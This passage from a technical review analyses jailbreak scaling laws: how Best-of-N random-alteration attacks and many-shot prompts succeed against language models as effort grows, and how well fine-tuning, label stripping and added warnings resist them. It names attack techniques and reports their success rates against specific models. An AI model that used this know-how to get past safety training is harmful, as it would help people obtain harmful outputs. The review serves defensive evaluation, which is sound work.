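| Local exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

A Beta distribution allows for some steepening at the start. Its local exponent after N attempts is about b × N / (N + β), which reaches half of its final value b when N equals β. In the twelve fits by Feng and colleagues, β was never above about 16, so the exponent should be within about 5% of its final value by 300 attempts. But on Biroli's 7B model, it rose by another three quarters between 300 and 3,000 attempts.

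The most dramatic figure is less reliable. On the 3B model, with Granite as the judge, the local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 within a few hundred, with no sign of leveling off. But when Biroli had people check 500 answers without knowing the judges' verdicts, they found that only 14% of the answers Granite had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier had flagged. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful, so the steep end of the curve mostly reflects Granite's mistakes.

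The bell curve isn't exact either. Putting the fitted values for the 7B model under Granite into Biroli's formula gives local exponents of 0.95 at 1,000 attempts and 1.2 at 3,000, but the measured exponents were 0.74 and 0.89. This model seems to fall between a fixed exponent and the log-normal prediction. Biroli tested only open models with up to 9 billion parameters, because frontier models were too expensive and their terms of service forbid such attacks. Most of the runs also added random noise to the model's internal encoding of the prompt, which a customer of a closed model can't do. A smaller run that altered letters gave the same kind of distribution.

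### Curves that collapse

Some failure curves drop much faster than either law predicts. Halder and colleagues attacked Llama and OLMo models with two methods of finding text to insert in a prompt: GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. Repeated sampling gave a power law without the inserted text, but the failure rate of weaker models fell exponentially when it was added. The curve for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B clearly departed from a straight line under attack, while GPT-4.5's stayed close to a straight line. According to *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the main trends held on two benchmarks and for models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

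Halder and colleagues explain the collapse by the floor in their formula. Without an attack, some requests are almost perfectly safe, and a few of them never get an unsafe answer, however many samples are drawn. A strong inserted prompt gives every request a minimum chance of an unsafe answer, so with enough samples the attack succeeds on all of them. They support this with a mathematical model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which a longer inserted prompt acts like a stronger magnetic field that pulls the language model toward unsafe answers.

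Biroli offers a simpler explanation, that the benchmark has too few requests to keep following the power law, as happened in the three-request example by 10,000 attempts. Once the attacker has made more than 1/p attempts at the hardest request, the average failure rate is the chance that all attempts at that request have failed, divided by the number of requests, and this falls exponentially. To test the explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset's curve followed the full population's law until its hardest request dominated the average, which happened later for larger subsets.

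We can estimate when the collapse should happen. If the share of requests with p below x is x^b, the hardest of K requests has a p of roughly K^(−1/b). For 159 requests and b = 0.3, that is about one in 20 million, so no realistic test would reach the collapse. For b = 1, it is one in 159, and a test with a thousand attempts would go well past the collapse. For a weak model under a strong attack, the collapse would therefore come early even without a floor, so the contrast between Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4.5 does not favor one explanation over the other.

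A faulty judge is another possible cause. If it wrongly flags a share ε of harmless answers, every request is eventually counted as a success, and the failure rate becomes F(N) × (1 − ε)^N. This is the formula of Halder and colleagues with μ equal to about ε.

Adding requests to the benchmark would separate these explanations, because a collapse caused by the benchmark's size would move to larger N, while one caused by a true floor or by the judge's errors would not. Checking the late successes by hand would then distinguish a true floor from judge errors. Biroli ran the subset test only on random noise, and the model does not cover attacks such as GCG, so the collapse under inserted prompts remains unexplained.

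### Effort measured as computation

Counting attempts makes sense when every attempt costs about the same, but attacks like GCG spend most of their effort before they ask the target anything. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, therefore measured effort in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations needed to run the models. They compared attacks that optimize a string, refine a prompt through feedback, sample many prompts and pick the best, or breed prompts genetically. A saturating exponential fitted the results. A function of this kind has the form

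success = S × (1 − e^(−x/x₀))

where x is the computation spent, S is the ceiling and x₀ sets how quickly success approaches it.

Taken literally, this contradicts the power law, because the failure measure falls exponentially toward a plateau of 1 − S. But Wang and colleagues treat each attack as an optimization in which steps can build on earlier ones, so the independence assumption behind F(N) does not hold. The ceiling may also be a limit of the search method, which can get stuck. An attacker who restarts the search or switches methods could get past S, so 1 − S may not be the share of requests that a model will always refuse.

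Changing the unit of effort can change the exponent. If every attempt uses the same amount of computation, switching from attempts to FLOPs rescales the horizontal axis and leaves the exponent the same. If the computation for N attempts grows as N^c, the exponent b becomes b/c when effort is measured in FLOPs. In a conversation that resends all earlier messages with each new one, total computation grows roughly as N², which halves the exponent without making the model safer.

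Model size also complicates comparisons between models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that breaking half of the HarmBench requests with GCG took 20 times as much computation on the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5B version. With an attack that uses ready-made templates and needs less computation, the factor was only 2.8. By the paper's own formula for computation, the 7B model needs 14 times as many operations per token, so much of the factor of 20 reflects its size rather than its resistance.

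*Fair ASR* (2026) argues that FLOPs merge resources that limit attackers in different ways, and that outsiders usually don't know the exact figure for a closed model. It instead compares attacks by the number of calls they make to the target. Calls are also the better unit for judging a defense on a closed model, since the provider can count and limit them. For a defense on a single open model, either unit works as long as the tester uses the same one with and without the defense.

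### One exponent per combination

In the fits by Feng and colleagues, the exponent varies with the attack, the model and the judge. The first number in each cell comes from the HarmBench classifier and the second from a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attack | Against GPT-4.1-mini | Against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 / 0.15 | 1.44 / 1.01 |
| Random alterations | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.54 |
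| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.51 |

Neither model has the smaller exponent against every attack. GPT-4.1-mini's exponent is far smaller against ADV-LLM, an attack trained on a Llama model, but larger against Jailbreak-R1. Changing only the judge lowers the exponent for random alterations on Llama from 0.81 to 0.54. Someone who used one judge before adding a defense and the other afterwards could wrongly credit the defense with lowering the exponent.

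The table also shows why random alterations start out behind ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini but pass it by the fifteenth attempt, as described at the beginning. Under the HarmBench classifier, the exponent is 0.37 for random alterations and 0.16 for ADV-LLM. After 1,000 attempts, random alterations had broken 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM 75%. A defense that flattens the line for only one of these attacks may cause attackers to switch to the other, so its exponent should be calculated from the most successful of several attacks at each budget.

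The requests in a benchmark can also affect the exponent. Wang and colleagues found misinformation typically easier to obtain than other harms, and Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to fivefold between harm categories. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard categories has a wider spread of difficulty, which in Biroli's formula gives a smaller exponent at large N.

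### Telling a shift from a tilt

If the exponent drifts with the number of attempts, comparing the exponents fitted with and without a defense can't distinguish a shift in the curve from a change in its shape, even with perfect data. Take Biroli's fitted values for the 7B model and suppose that a defense cuts every success rate to 1% of what it was. The formula then gives a local exponent at 1,000 attempts of 0.18 instead of 0.95, but the defense has only shifted the curve to the right by a factor of 100. The attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to reach any given failure rate, and at 1,000 attempts the tester is now measuring a flatter part of the same curve.

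The effort multiplier avoids this problem because it compares the two curves at equal failure rates. If the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to bring the failure rate down to 90%, to 70% and to 50%, the defense shifted the curve. If the multipliers are instead 30, 100 and 300, the defense tilted it. This comparison works whether the underlying curve is straight, bent or collapsing. The tester can check for a shift on a chart by sliding the defended curve left to see whether it lands on the undefended one.

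A full comparison would go as follows:

1. Run the same attack on the same requests, with the same judge and the same maximum number of attempts, once with the defense and once without.
2. Continue after the first success on each request, so that each request yields an estimate of p and not just a stopping time.
3. Have people check a sample of the flagged answers, above all those for the hardest requests.
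4. Fit both curves over the same range of N, with points evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale so that the crowded upper end does not dominate.
5. Treat unbroken requests as censored, which means telling the fit only that p was low enough to produce no success in the attempts made.
6. Report local exponents at several values of N and effort multipliers at several failure rates.
7. Repeat the whole calculation on benchmarks resampled from the original requests, with replacement, and report the spread of the results.

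The two curves have to cover overlapping ranges of failure rates, which takes many more attempts when the defense is strong. In the example above, the undefended model's failure rate drops to 25% after about 200 attempts per request. The defended model's rate reaches 25% after 20,000, which for 400 requests means generating and judging eight million answers. With 1,000 attempts per request, the defended model's failure rate would fall only to 77%, and the tester could compare only the top of the two curves, where most kinds of defense look alike.

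The resampling in step 7 has to draw requests as well as attempts. Hughes and colleagues resampled only the attempts within each request, so their error bars reflect random variation between attempts but not the choice of the 159 requests. Biroli and Ehghaghi and colleagues resampled the requests.

### Errors that look like a tilt

With too few requests, the exponent can appear to change by chance. The uncertainty formula of Feng and colleagues gives a standard error of about 0.036 for an exponent of 0.4 (with β = 4) estimated from 159 requests, however many attempts the tester makes at each. If the estimates with and without the defense are independent, the difference between them has a 95% margin of about ±0.10, a quarter of the exponent. With 40 requests, the margin is ±0.20. Using the same requests both times narrows the margin somewhat if the defense leaves their order of difficulty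 mostly unchanged.

For a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues found that making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests gives the most precise estimate of the exponent. This result depends on the assumption that p follows a Beta distribution across requests. With only ten attempts per request, a tester cannot distinguish a p of one in a thousand from one in a million, so the estimate of the tail comes almost entirely from the assumed formula. A tester who wants to know whether the exponent changes with N needs many attempts per request as well as many requests.

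Judge errors can make the line look too steep or too flat. The human check in Biroli's study implies that the HarmBench classifier, the more reliable of the two judges, raised roughly one false alarm per 1,700 attempts. These were not spread evenly across requests, since five of the 400 were never flagged in 10,000 attempts. If they had been, a model with a true exponent of 0.3 would appear to have one of about 0.9 at 1,000 attempts. False alarms distort the slope most for a strong defense, where true successes are rare and they make up more of the flagged attempts, so they can hide a real change in the exponent.

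Requiring both judges to agree cuts false alarms to about one in 6,500 attempts, but the judges then miss many harmful answers. These misses affect the measured curve as an output filter would, shifting it if the miss rate is even and possibly changing its slope if the rate is uneven.

The Best-of-N data had the opposite distortion. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking each request at its first flagged answer, and people later reclassified some of those answers as harmless. Those requests then counted as unbroken even though the attack had ended early, which flattened the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large N. Hughes and colleagues recognized this as an artifact, but with less checking it would have looked like a plateau or a smaller exponent.

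Dropping the unbroken requests makes the remaining ones look too similar in difficulty. When Biroli left out requests with fewer than three successes, 80 of 100 remained for Llama-3.1-8B, and the fitted spread of difficulty, σ, fell from 1.89 to 1.36. Since the exponent at large N scales as 1/σ², the smaller spread would make the exponent grow almost twice as fast with log N. A good defense leaves more requests unbroken, so this mistake removes more requests from the defended model's data than from the undefended model's and hides part of the defense's benefit. Counting the unbroken requests as impossible errs in the other direction, as the 12-point misses of the simple forecasting method showed.

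A plateau also looks like a tilt if the tester leaves it out of the formula. In the previous section's example, a defense that made a tenth of requests unbreakable appeared to halve the exponent. The trend of the local exponent helps identify a plateau, because the local exponent falls with N under a plateau and rises under a log-normal law. When both are present, the two trends can partly cancel and produce a misleadingly straight line. Feng and colleagues give a version of their law that includes a share of unbreakable requests. Fitting both this version and the ordinary one shows whether a plateau is needed to explain the data.

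Finally, testers can go wrong by fitting −log(ASR) in place of the failure rate F. At 10% success −log(ASR) is 2.30 and F is 0.90, and a defense pushes success down into exactly this range. Take a model with b = 0.3 and β = 3, and a defense that cuts every success rate to 1% of its former value, which is a pure shift. Lines through the results at 100 and 10,000 attempts have these slopes:

| Quantity on the vertical axis | Without the defense | With the defense |
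|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, F | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| −log(ASR) | 0.33 | 0.40 |

One tester would report that the defense improved the exponent, and the other that the defense worsened it. The first result comes from the early bend in the curve, which the defended model is still in at 100 attempts, and the second comes from the choice of axis. In both cases, the effort multiplier is about 100 at every failure rate.

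## Safety training against many-shot attacks

Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of training against many-shot attacks, the ordinary training that turns a raw language model into an assistant and training on examples of the attack itself. Both raised the intercept but left the exponent unchanged. A later experiment on a small open model did bring the exponent closer to zero, but over a shorter range of prompt lengths.

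### Training that raised only the intercept

Ordinary training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers in example conversations. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anil and colleagues took snapshots of the model at several points in both stages and measured the NLL of harmful answers after different numbers of shots. They tested insults to the user in both stages and help with deception only in reinforcement learning. As training went on, harmful answers became less likely with few shots, but additional shots lowered their NLL as steeply as before.

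"Many-shot Jailbreaking" then tested training on the attack itself. The supervised data paired many-shot prompts of up to ten shots with harmless replies, and the tests used up to 30 shots. For reinforcement learning, the paper used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harm-avoidance prompts in its training mix with many-shot prompts, also of up to ten shots. The scoring model penalized harmful answers. Both methods raised the intercept but hardly changed the exponent, and the plateau K did not shift significantly. Making many-shot prompts as much as half of the reinforcement learning mix did not qualitatively change these results.

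The same training did flatten the slope for harmless answers to about zero when the examples in the prompt showed such answers. The model already gave harmless answers, so more examples taught it nothing new. Harmful examples contradict the model's training, so they still carry information. To flatten the slope for harmful answers, training has to stop the model from learning from such examples, which is harder than teaching it the right answer.

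Some of the measured rise in the intercept may not reflect added safety, because the NLL of the harmless test answers also rose during reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues think this probably happened because the model's writing style had moved away from the fixed answers used for scoring. Reinforcement learning can also change how random a model's word choices are, and they ran extra tests to rule that out as the main reason for the rise. A change of style would also raise the NLL of the harmful test answers, so the NLL could overstate how much safer the model became.

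### Format and model size

A chat prompt uses labels to separate the user's words from the assistant's. A provider could look for repeated labels inside a user's message, so Anil and colleagues tested the attack on the insult task with the two labels swapped, with the labels translated into another language, and with "Question" and "Answer" in their place. These changes moved the intercept substantially but barely affected the slope. They also made the attack somewhat more effective, possibly because safety training had never covered those formats. As the prompt went on, the model's internal representations of the unfamiliar labels became more like those of the real ones, which may be why the slope barely changed.

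Across five sizes of the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, which means they learned faster from the examples in the prompt. If training doubles C, the attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many shots, which is 16 times as many for an exponent of 0.25 but four times as many for 0.5. Safety training that raised the intercept by the same amount would therefore protect a larger model less.

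### Learning from examples in the prompt

Anil and colleagues suspect that the exponent is hard to change because the attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which models need for ordinary tasks too. When they gave models harmless examples from six tasks, including trivia and commonsense questions, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer also fell as a power law in the number of examples. If the same mechanism produces both curves, a defense that flattens the curve for attacks may weaken ordinary in-context learning.

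The evidence for a shared mechanism is indirect. Anil and colleagues analyzed a simplified model of induction heads, the parts of a language model that look for earlier occurrences of a pattern and copy what came next. They found two mechanisms that each produce a power law, but left it to later work to check whether real models use either one. They also cited a theoretical result that if a model updates on its prompt by Bayes' rule, some sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behavior the model is capable of.

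Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that harmful examples in a prompt act like a brief, temporary round of training on harmful data. They tracked how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B internally represented a fixed harmful question as the number of shots rose from 1 to 16. They found that the representation moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones.

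The measured shift grows steadily with more shots, but the formula for it does not predict continued growth because it averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them up. Chen and colleagues do not derive a power law from the formula.

Some failed defenses support the link more strongly. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) added vectors to a model's internal activations to help it distinguish its own words from text that a user had made up. Across the vectors, layers and strengths they tried, every version was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to also disrupt ordinary processing of the prompt. Fine-tuning these vectors into the model did not reliably work better than fine-tuning alone.

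### How much a higher intercept is worth

Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might protect a model with a limited context window (the maximum prompt length it accepts). With an exponent of 0.5, each unit added to the intercept, log C, multiplies the required attack length by about 7, so adding three units multiplies it by about 400.

They object that combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again, and they tested two such combinations. The first added a jailbreak that pits the model's instructions to be helpful against its safety training, and it made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length. The second added a computer-optimized string of text, which helped the attack greatly when the prompt had no examples but much less when it had many, perhaps because the string works only at certain positions. Because the first combination worked at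 every length, they consider it unclear whether a defense that doesn't change the exponent can last.

None of the researchers' training runs produced either remedy they named, a smaller exponent or a higher plateau K. They left open whether a qualitatively different kind of training would work, but expected it to be hard to find one without unwanted side effects.

### A flatter line on a small model

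Ackerman and Panickssery reported such a change on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the whole model on about 4,000 examples made up of many-shot attacks, ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles. The attacks had 8 to 49 shots if the shots answered harmful questions and 8 to 65 if they insulted the user. Each attack ended with the model refusing or answering politely. Half of the attacks used the real user and assistant labels, and the other half used invented ones. Attackers must invent labels when a provider strips the real ones out of user messages, a defense called input sanitization.

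The tests used 100 target questions from each of four sets, with up to 48 shots. Harmful1 and Insults contain held-out questions from the sources used in training, and Harmful2 and Harmful3 come from other sources. The table gives the slope of the log NLL, with the paper's confidence intervals. A negative slope means more shots help the attacker.

| Test set | Original model, labels stripped | Fine-tuned, real labels | Fine-tuned, labels stripped |
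|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022 ± 0.002 | −0.011 ± 0.002 | −0.013 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003 ± 0.001 | +0.010 ± 0.001 | +0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007 ± 0.002 | +0.002 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 | +0.005 ± 0.001 |

With the real labels, the original model's slopes on the three harmful-question sets were significantly steeper than those in the first column. On Insults the slope was −0.013 ± 0.001 with or without the real labels, so removing them changed only the intercept. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' formatting test, which also used insults, except that their label changes helped the attacker and removing the labels here hurt the attacker. Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three sets and left a shallow one on Harmful1.

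These slopes are on a different scale from α. The vertical axis shows the logarithm of the average NLL per token, and the reported values are most consistent with a horizontal axis that counts doublings of the number of shots. For example, the fine-tuned Harmful1 line with labels stripped falls from 0.10 to 0.03 at 0.013 per step, which takes between five and six steps, and 48 shots is about 5.6 doublings of one shot. On this reading, a slope of −0.022 corresponds to an exponent of 0.03 if the vertical axis uses natural logarithms, or 0.07 if it uses base ten.

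These exponents are small partly because of how they were measured. Whether the model refuses depends mostly on the first few words of its answer, and the exact wording of the rest adds the kind of plateau described earlier, which no number of shots can remove. A straight-line fit has no K, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning lowered α or raised K, though Anil and colleagues would accept either as a remedy. However, a higher K could not produce the upward slope on Harmful2, where the fine-tuned model resisted longer attacks more strongly. The model may have learned to treat a long run of bad examples as a reason to refuse. As explained earlier, a defense must grow stronger with prompt length to lower α, and this one did so on Harmful2.

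The answers also improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to the longest attacks, which had 28 shots on Harmful3 and 48 on the others. The table shows the percentage they judged inappropriate, averaged over the two models.

| Test set | Original model | Original, labels stripped | Fine-tuned, real labels | Fine-tuned, labels stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
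| Harmful2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Stripping labels alone stopped the attack on the three harmful-question sets, but failed on Insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because the model is weak and struggles to make sense of unfamiliar labels, and that it would help a larger model less. They also generated each answer by always taking the model's most likely next word. A model that refuses under this rule can still have a small chance of complying when its words are sampled at random, which an attacker could exploit by trying repeatedly.

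### Effects on ordinary abilities

If many-shot attacks and ordinary in-context learning share mechanisms, reducing the attack's power-law exponent should have made the model worse at learning from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a puzzle in which the model is given strings of ones and zeros paired with strings of the words "even" and "odd", and must infer the rule from up to 64 examples. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. This is some evidence that training can block one use of in-context learning and spare the rest, but it comes from a single simple task, and the training data included number puzzles meant to protect this ability.

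On 200 harmless requests that look suspicious, the fine-tuned model refused significantly less often than the original, and on 200 harmful ones it refused at least as often. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, was 7.73, compared with 7.85 before fine-tuning, a difference well within the margin of error.

Fine-tuning clearly hurt only the model's style. When the judges compared answers in long, harmless conversations, they preferred the original model's answer in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the fine-tuned model's shorter explanations and fewer lists, and they expect that more varied training conversations would fix it. But the judges preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals, which were more specific to the request.

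### Why the two results may differ

Ackerman and Panickssery write that without the invented labels in the training data, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. This is plausible, since a model that sees many label styles cannot rely on any one of them to recognize the attack.

The two experiments also used different prompt lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts of up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, so most of their test lengths lay outside the training range. The Llama experiment tested no prompt longer than those in its training data. If training protects a model only up to about the length of its training prompts, the line would keep falling in the first experiment and be flat in the second. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the unchanged exponent on the Claude models means that the line also stayed steep below ten shots, where the training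 did apply.

Model size is another possible explanation. Smaller models in the Claude 2.0 family learned more slowly from examples, so fine-tuning probably had less to overcome in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The "original" Llama model in these comparisons was also already partly defended. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Meta had reported using supervised fine-tuning to improve Llama 3.1's resistance to many-shot attacks. Anil and colleagues, by contrast, started their targeted reinforcement learning from a snapshot that had not yet gone through that stage.

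A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on attacks of up to ten shots and another on attacks of up to 50, with and without invented labels, and then test both on attacks of several hundred shots. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether the flattening still occurs in models that learn faster from examples.

### Projecting to 256 shots

On Harmful1, where a downward slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated how many shots the attack would need to work again. Comparing NLL values with the judges' verdicts, they concluded that jailbreaks begin at an NLL of about 1.0 per token, which is zero on the log axis. The fine-tuned model's line would reach that threshold at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as roughly four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens.

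That limit applies to the earlier Llama 3. Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues tested it at that length. A 256-shot attack would fit easily, so someone could check the projection on the same model.

The projection is also very sensitive to small changes in the slope. With the published intercept of 0.10 and slope of −0.011, the line crosses zero after about 550 shots. Using the ends of the slope's confidence interval instead moves the crossing to about 200 or about 2,200 shots. Zero is also a loose threshold. With labels stripped, the original model's log NLL was already −0.06 at 48 shots, yet the judges found 99% of its answers appropriate.

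The lines do tilt when measured by the effort-multiplier method of the previous section. Against attacks with invented labels on Harmful1, the original model's line reaches a log NLL of zero after about 5 shots and the fine-tuned model's after about 200, a multiplier of roughly 40. The lines reach a log NLL of −0.06 after about 30 and 5,000 shots, a multiplier of roughly 160. However, the 5,000-shot figure comes from extending the fine-tuned line about a hundred times beyond the longest prompt tested.

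### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

A provider can also defend a model without retraining it by adding text to the user's prompt. Anil and colleagues tried two versions against a 205-shot attack on deception requests, which succeeded 61% of the time without a defense. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced this only to 54%. Putting written warnings about jailbreaks both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured whether the warnings worsened responses to ordinary requests.

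The drop from 61% to 2% is not enough to determine whether the warnings shifted the line or changed its slope, because lines of any slope can pass through a single point. In the paper's main experiment, one shot got harmful answers to 0.4% of deception requests. If we assume, for illustration, that −log(ASR) follows a power law in the number of shots, that rate and the 61% at 205 shots give an undefended exponent of about 0.45. The warnings could have multiplied −log(ASR) by eight at every shot count and kept that exponent, or kept the one-shot rate and cut the exponent to about 0.06. Both would give 2% at 205 shots, but at 2,000 shots the first would give about 25% and the second about 3%.

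Shorter prompts would distinguish the shifted line from the tilted one only with a very large sample. At 32 shots, the shifted line predicts a success rate of about 0.01% and the tilted line about 1%. Anil and colleagues report a similar pattern for shorter attacks, but a success rate near zero fits both lines. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) would have distinguished them with fewer samples.

Chen and colleagues tested added text at several prompt lengths. Their defense, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange, a harmful question followed by a refusal, after the user's final question. On Llama-3.1-8B, this exchange cut the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. This matches the earlier contrast between refusals placed in front of the prompt and warnings placed on both sides of it.

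They explain the result as a corrective training step that pulls the representation of the harmful question back to where the model refuses it. This cannot be literally correct, because these models process text from left to right, so text placed after a question cannot change the model's representation of that question, only what the model computes next. The simpler explanation is that the last text before the answer carries extra weight.

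The table shows the results of Chen and colleagues for prompts of 32 to 256 shots.

| Model | Success without the defense | Highest success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Peak of 63.5%, at 64 shots | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0% at 32 shots, 39.5% at 256 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% at 256 shots | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% at 256 shots | 2.5% |

The published numbers do not establish whether the defense flattened the line or only shifted it, even though the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low across an eightfold range of shot counts. On Qwen2.5-7B without the defense, −log(ASR) fell by a factor of 1.6 between 32 and 256 shots. If the defense had only shifted the line, the ASR could have risen from about 0.4% to 3.5% over the same range and still stayed under the reported ceiling.

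The main results table lists a defended attack success rate of 3.5% at 32 shots, which would mean a flat line. The table's numbers may be for longer prompts, though, because it lists an undefended rate of 39.5% at 32 shots, while the description of the curve gives 22.0%. A few percent could also be false positives from the automated judge, Llama Guard 3, which would look equally flat.

Chen and colleagues found almost no loss in performance on tests of reasoning, long documents and over-refusal. They did not test an attacker who knows about the added exchange and writes a prompt to counteract it, and they suggest studying more adaptive attackers in future work.

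They also compared SafeEnd with two training defenses, MTSA and MUSE, which fine-tune a model on multi-turn attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, MTSA cut many-shot attack success from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE cut it to 25.0%. MUSE also raised the refusal rate on harmless questions from 9% to 28% on one test, the opposite of what Ackerman and Panickssery saw. They measured each training defense at only one prompt length, so we can't infer anything about its exponent.

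### Longer prompts and newer models

The power law may not hold across a full context window. Kim and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 clearly harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. When the prompt also instructed the model to drop its usual caution, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and rose again near the maximum length. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until that final rise. Chen and colleagues found that attack success on undefended Llama also peaked before the end of the tested range.

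An exponent fitted to part of such a curve can be positive or negative, depending on the part. A test that stops at 48 shots could show a flat line and miss a rise near 128,000 tokens. The results make it riskier to extend any fitted line by a factor of ten. They do not directly contradict the many-shot law, because Kim and colleagues counted successful answers instead of measuring the NLL, and their instructions changed the attack.

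The number of shots may also be the wrong measure of attacker effort. Kim and colleagues filled 128,000-token prompts with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples and found that attack success followed prompt length more closely than the number of examples. If length matters more, an attacker with a fixed number of tokens gains little by shortening the examples, and defenses should be compared at equal token counts.

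They found that a long run of harmless questions and answers weakened refusals in Llama models at least as much as a run of harmful ones. Before Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, harmful examples worked on it and harmless ones did not. After that training, harmful examples worked less well and harmless ones better. This suggests that training against the standard attack can leave a model vulnerable to a different one, or even make it more vulnerable. Ackerman and Panickssery trained only on attacks with harmful examples, and they did not test a harmful question after a long, harmless conversation.

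The plain many-shot attack has become less effective on some newer models. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of about 10% against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A different attack, which escalates gradually over a conversation, succeeded on 100% of the requests in one benchmark for GPT-4o and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if adding shots had not raised the many-shot success rate at all, those two models would still have been vulnerable to an attacker who used the other method.

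## Safety training against repeated attempts

In a many-shot attack, the attacker puts all their effort into one prompt. Best-of-N instead relies on chance, sending many random variations of the same request. In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues measured how well this works against commercial models trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Six commercial models

Each attempt altered one of the 159 HarmBench requests by shuffling letters inside words, capitalizing letters at random and occasionally changing a character. GPT-4o judged the answers. Filters discarded answers that were very short or only restated the request, and people read every answer still flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave even incomplete information relevant to the request, so some successes do not amount to working instructions.

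The table shows the share of requests that the text attack broke within each attempt budget. The last two columns give the values of a and b that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the same data with the formula −log(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 2.63 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 3.64 | 0.49 |
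| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 3.44 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 6.16 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 6.30 | 0.26 |

The source lists the fitted values for Claude 3 Opus under the name "Claude 3.5 Opus", apparently by mistake. All six fits overestimate the attack success rate at 10,000 attempts by one to five percentage points.

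Hughes and colleagues concluded that the slope is consistent for many models while the intercept varies significantly. If so, the developers' different kinds of safety training moved the line up or down without changing its slope, as training did against many-shot attacks. The fitted values only partly support this. The largest a, which sets the intercept, is 2.4 times the smallest, and the largest b, which sets the slope, is 1.9 times the smallest. But differences in b matter more because the number of attempts needed depends on 1/b.

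By the formula, an attacker breaks half of the requests after about 29 attempts on GPT-4o mini and about 5,500 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Giving GPT-4o mini the intercept of Gemini 1.5 Pro would raise the required attempts from 29 to 89, while giving it the exponent instead would raise them to about 650. The exponents, although described as "similar", therefore account for more of the gap than the intercepts do.

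The fits trade a off against b, so a comparison of effort multipliers on the measured curves is safer. Interpolating between the published success rates gives these results:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 2 times as many attempts as GPT-4o to reach 42% success, and about 6 times as many to reach 78%.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro took 2.4 times as many attempts as Gemini 1.5 Flash to reach 12%, and 4.4 times as many to reach 50%.
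- Gemini 1.5 Pro took 31 times as many attempts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reach 34%, and 41 times as many to reach 50%.

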